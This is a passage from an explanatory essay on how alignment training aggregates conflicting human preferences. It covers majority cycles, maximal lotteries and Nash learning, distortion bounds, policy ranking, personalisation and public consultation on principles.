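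Developers could use the same design to test rules by training on the same data with the sum, product and minimum rules, then using the hidden ratings to see who gains and who loses. They would need more than one comparison per person to apply the product and minimum rules. The results would also depend on how they rescaled the ratings, so they should repeat the calculation with one group's utilities doubled and with a different zero. If the same people still gain and lose, the choice of scale matters less than the choice of rule.

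## Can training avoid comparing people's utilities?

Developers can train a model without knowing whose preferences are stronger. They can count majorities, rank policies, give different people different responses, or ask people to agree on principles. But where people still disagree about what a system should do, each of these methods gives their views some weight, usually an equal one. That is a decision about how people compare, even if nobody measures their utilities. (Utility in this section means strength of preference.)

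### When majorities go in a circle

Suppose people rank three responses as follows.

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | X | Y | Z |
| 35% | Y | Z | X |
| 25% | Z | X | Y |

Response X beats Y with 65% of the vote, Y beats Z with 75%, and Z beats X with 60%. Whichever response a system gives, a majority prefers one of the other two.

Social choice theorists have a rule for such cases that gives each response a probability instead of picking a single winner. It chooses a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities that no alternative beats on average. In the example, the maximal lottery gives X 50% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30%. We can check this by comparing it with always giving X. Half the time both give X, and each tie counts as half a win. Since 35% of people prefer Y to X and 60% prefer Z to X, the lottery wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6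 = 50% of comparisons. It also wins 50% against Y and against Z.

When three responses form a cycle, the lottery picks each one with probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two. If X beats Y by 30 percentage points, Y beats Z by 50, and Z beats X by 20, the lottery picks X with probability 50%, Y with 20%, and Z with 30%. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it.

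Ordinary training, which roughly follows the Borda count, picks Y here because Y has the highest average win rate, at 55%, against 52.5% for X and 42.5% for Z. If 3% of the population moved from the second group to the first, ordinary training would switch to X, while the lottery would change only slightly, to 50%, 14% and 36%. Munos, Valko and colleagues give a similar example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and count this stability as an advantage.

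Their method trains a language model towards such a lottery. It takes its name from the Nash equilibrium of game theory and has nothing to do with the product rule. Instead of a reward model, the developers train a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

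maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

During training, the current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely the policy's response is to be preferred to the opponent's. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies. Without that penalty, and for a single prompt, the result is exactly a maximal lottery.

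In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) found that Nash-type training behaved as the theory predicts. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each test. Three people in five preferred blue to red and red to green, and the other two preferred red to green and green to blue. Ordinary training made the model output red almost every time, although most people liked blue best. When green was not an option, the model output blue. Nash-type training produced blue in both cases. When the simulated preferences formed an even cycle, it produced each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary training settled on green, an arbitrary choice.

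Cycles may be common when a model can write many responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. The proof treats all responses symmetrically, but people agree that many responses are bad. A cycle among bad responses also does no harm if some other response beats them all.

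With a lottery, two people who ask the same medical question may get conflicting answers. In the example, the system gives Z 30% of the time, although three-quarters of people prefer Y. The lottery also doesn't fully solve the problem of near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a response don't affect the lottery, but slightly different copies can, however small the difference.

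Developers also have limited control over how often a model gives each response. They might want these frequencies to match a target, for example the range of opinion in the population. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise preferences into the game's payoffs can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target.

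This approach needs no unit or zero for anyone's utility, but a majority margin counts each person equally, much as the Borda count does. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, the lottery stays the same even if the 25% who rank Z first have a hundred times as much at stake as everyone else.

### What it costs to ignore strength

Economists and computer scientists measure this loss as distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility a method achieves. They usually report the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility could be as low as half of what was possible.

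Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for preference training. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with log-odds equal to k times the difference in utility. The number k is the same for everyone, and a larger k means more consistent choices. Their main result is that, when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

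D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

even with unlimited data. Nash learning achieves exactly this. For ordinary training without a penalty, they prove only that the distortion is at most D², and that its worst case is greater than D.

The table translates k into the chance that someone picks a response worth 0 to them over a response worth 1.

| Chance of picking the worse response | k | Nash learning (best possible) | Upper limit for ordinary training |
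|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 1.64 | 2.68 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 4.61 | 21.2 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes carry information about strength.

A small example shows why no method can do better. For the third row, suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from the others, while the remaining 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. When A is compared with another response, the minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks the other response only about 61% of the time. These choices cancel out, so every pair of responses splits evenly. A has an average utility of about 0.19 and the others about 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest. With many other responses available, a method that guesses will almost always miss A, and people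 will get less than half the average utility A would have given them.

A second comparison from each person could in principle reveal which response is A. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to every rule that avoids favouring a response that loses to every other response in a majority vote. These rules include Borda and maximal lotteries.

The proof that Nash learning achieves the limit is short. With k at 4.60, the choice curve always satisfies

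P(x over y) − 0.5 ≤ 1.15 × u(x) − 0.49 × u(y).

Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the left side is at least zero on average. The right side is a weighted difference of utilities, so we can replace each utility with its average. The highest average utility is therefore at most 1.15/0.49, or about 2.34, times the Nash policy's. The same argument works if both policies must stay equally close to the starting model.

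That restriction affects ordinary training much more, making its worst-case distortion grow exponentially with k. Suppose k is again 4.60 and three responses have the following utilities.

| Response | Utility for 96% of people | Utility for 4% of people | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

If nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C, a reward model ranks A and B by how often they beat C, so B comes out slightly ahead. This would hardly matter if the policy could choose C. But if the starting model almost never writes C, the penalty keeps the new policy from writing C much more often. Training then moves the policy from A towards B, which gives people about a fifth of the utility that A does.

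The failure occurs only when the compared responses differ greatly from what the starting model writes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on this mismatch, analyse training that caps the rewards, and call ordinary training "a decent utilitarian aligner". Developers who compare responses written by the starting model have less reason to worry, although Gölz and colleagues could not establish how well ordinary training does in that case.

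None of this shows that a method can do without comparisons, because distortion depends on them. Calculating it means adding up people's utilities, which requires a common unit. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 doesn't fully set that unit, since someone may use only part of the range. Using the same k for everyone settles the rest, by treating people who choose equally consistently as having equally strong preferences. Suppose the 81% in the first example are a third as sensitive as the minority to the same difference in utility. Their choices would then imply a utility of 0.3 for each response other than A, or an average of 0.24 across everyone. That is more than A's 0.19, so A, which seemed best, is now the worst, although everyone's choices are the same.

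Distortion is also a ratio, so the utility scale must have a meaningful zero. If we added 1 to all the utilities in that example, the averages would be about 1.19 and 1.08, and the distortion would fall from 2.3 to 1.1. These figures are a good argument for Nash learning as an approximation to the sum rule only if a developer accepts the assumptions, though a developer who rejects them can still use the method.

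### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) develops another approach for systems that act over many steps. It starts with a separate reward function for each person and keeps only the order in which that function ranks policies. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change that order.

There are infinitely many policies, so nobody can list them. Alamdari and colleagues instead represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a region, and a person's score for a policy is the share of that region's volume containing policies they like less. A score of 70% means the person prefers the policy to 70% of all possible policies.

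Voting rules can then use these scores. A Borda count adds them up. Another rule maximises the lowest individual score, much like the minimum rule but without requiring comparable utilities. A third gives people equal veto power. With ten people, each in turn removes the remaining policies they like least, amounting to just under a tenth of the original set, and the system picks from what is left.

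However much people disagree, some policy gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%. The policy at the region's centre of gravity does this, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The following example, adapted from theirs, shows why the guarantee can't be much higher. Suppose there are three responses, and each of three people hates a different one and is indifferent between the other two. Under any policy, at least one person gets the response they hate at least a third of the time. Policies that produce that response at least a third of the time make up 4/9 of all policies, so that person's score is at most 4/9, or about 44%. With more people and responses, this upper limit falls towards 37%.

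In one experiment, a system could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. The penalties in people's reward functions varied randomly in size. The sum rule nearly ignored one person. Inequality on the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone gains equally, was 0.44 for the sum rule, 0.29 for leximin and about 0.02 for both the Borda count and the rule that maximises the lowest score.

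These results depend on how the researchers measured gains. They scored each person's worst policy as 0 and best policy as 1, which assumes that everyone had the same amount at stake. If a larger penalty meant that a person would really suffer more from an incident, that would have been a reason to favour that person under the sum rule.

Equal treatment of people's rankings also depends on how we count policies. Suppose Ann wants response X and Bob wants Y. The rule that maximises the lowest score picks a policy that gives each response half the time. Now add Y2, a reworded copy of Y that Bob likes just as much. This creates more ways to give Bob what he wants, so a policy has to please him more often to get the same score from him. The rule then picks a policy that gives X only 29% of the time, although neither person's tastes have changed.

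The method is also hard to compute at scale. The experiment had 243 situations, six actions and at most ten people, and estimating the scores required 500,000 random policies. Alamdari and colleagues say that the method needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, situations and actions. A language model can write far more responses than that.

Ranking a short list of finished answers is more practical. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a "jury" of personal reward models. For each prompt, the language model writes several candidate answers, each reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. Only the order of each model's scores matters, so the scores don't need a shared unit or zero point. As in multi-party training, the jurors' rewards share a few patterns, so developers can add new people by asking them a small number of questions, without retraining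 the rest of the system. Freedman wants to use the jury to keep a system from preserving outdated values.

The main voting rule in this proposal is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. In the example with a majority cycle, it eliminates Z, whose supporters then help X beat Y. The runoff therefore picks X, while the Borda count picks Y and a maximal lottery chooses randomly among all three. In tests with simulated people from different centuries, Freedman found that both the voting rule and the choice of jurors could substantially change the outcome. Each juror has one vote, so whoever selects the jury decides how much influence each group gets.

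### Giving different people different responses

If people don't have to share a response, many conflicts disappear. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from a blunt answer and 0 from a gentle one, and the other half get the reverse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* points out that any single policy gives an average utility of 1/2. A system that gives each group the answer it prefers has an average utility of 1.

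Personalisation gives each person the best response available to them, so the sum, product and minimum rules all select the same responses, whatever unit and zero we choose for each person. This is the strongest argument for personalisation, because it doesn't depend on how we compare the two groups.

The difficulty is finding out what each person wants. Many users supply too little data for a model of their own, so developers again rely on shared patterns, or learn from groups of similar people. Groups can overlap, since one user may be a doctor, a parent and a Spanish speaker. Ten such groups can combine in up to 1,024 ways, too many to learn separately. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* describes a version of Nash learning that trains one policy for all the groups and needs only one comparison per person. The policy achieves the limit D for every group at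 once, and comes close to a distortion of 1 for groups whose members share a favourite.

In the paper's test with four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same policy. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group's best fixed policy would have given its members 28% more utility than they received. The test used coffee drinkers' ratings of their own coffee, which doesn't affect anyone else.

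Many responses affect people other than the user. Someone who asks for help writing fake reviews or a threatening letter may be delighted with the result, but the victims have no say in it. If two people's assistants negotiate a price, a gain for one user is a loss for the other. A system that recommends which patient should receive a kidney can't give each patient a different answer. In such cases, someone has to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

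Personalisation can make the comparison between people harder to see. A reward model trained only on a user's satisfaction gives that user full weight and everyone else none, which is a more extreme comparison than equal weighting. Rules against harmful requests correct for this, but the developer has to choose those rules for everyone. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and note that some researchers want to limit it for this reason. A user may prefer a flattering account of a political dispute, but the consequences also affect other voters.

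### Agreeing on principles

People who want different answers may still agree on how a system should decide. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate could both accept a chatbot that explains each side accurately and doesn't campaign for either, without either person having to know how strongly the other feels.

Several philosophers and computer scientists want to base training on such agreements. In 2025, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling described alignment as "the fair treatment of claims" and argued that AI systems should follow principles that result from a fair process. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected by a system should negotiate standards suited to its role, and that the system should meet them. Similarly, we judge doctors by professional standards, not by whether they maximise the total satisfaction of everyone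 with an opinion about their work.

This approach lets people discuss principles, give reasons and change their minds, which no formula for combining utilities can do. It can also protect someone whose preferences are unpopular. For example, a principle that a chatbot must not reveal private information still applies when thousands of people are curious about that information.

But people rarely all agree, and when they don't, choosing principles also requires an aggregation rule. Suppose a company has room for only one of two principles. The first has the support of 90% of a large group that makes up four-fifths of the population, but only 20% of a small group that makes up the rest. The second has the support of 70% of the large group and 60% of the small one. A simple vote picks the first principle, by 76% to 68%. If we multiply the support in the two groups, the second wins by 0.42 to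 0.18, and it also wins if we compare only the support in the less supportive group. Voting on principles is therefore a social choice problem. Freedman reports that Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that pooling feedback into a single reward model is one too.

Requiring everyone's consent avoids the vote but raises Nash's bargaining problem again. If the company will release its model anyway, people who like the current version can refuse every change. The result then depends on what happens without agreement, which also set the zero point for the product rule.

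Agreement on general principles can also hide disagreement about cases. Most people would accept "be honest" and "be kind", but they may disagree about what a chatbot should tell a grieving parent who asks whether a child's death was preventable. Halpern and colleagues make this point about constitutional AI, a training method in which a model's developers write down principles and an AI system uses them to judge responses. They say that the list of principles is itself a product of aggregation, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

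Companies have experimented with public input on such questions. In 2023, OpenAI started a programme called "Democratic inputs to AI", and Meta convened a citizens' assembly on AI. In work published in 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model on principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it intends. OpenAI found broad agreement with the Model Spec and changed some passages where people disagreed with it.

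A company can learn what people think from consultations like these, but it still decides whom to ask, how to combine their answers and which changes to adopt. A survey that gives every respondent one vote gives the same weight to someone who will never use the system and someone who relies on it for medical advice. That may be fair, as it is in elections, but the justification has to be that people deserve an equal say, because the survey doesn't show that they have equal stakes.
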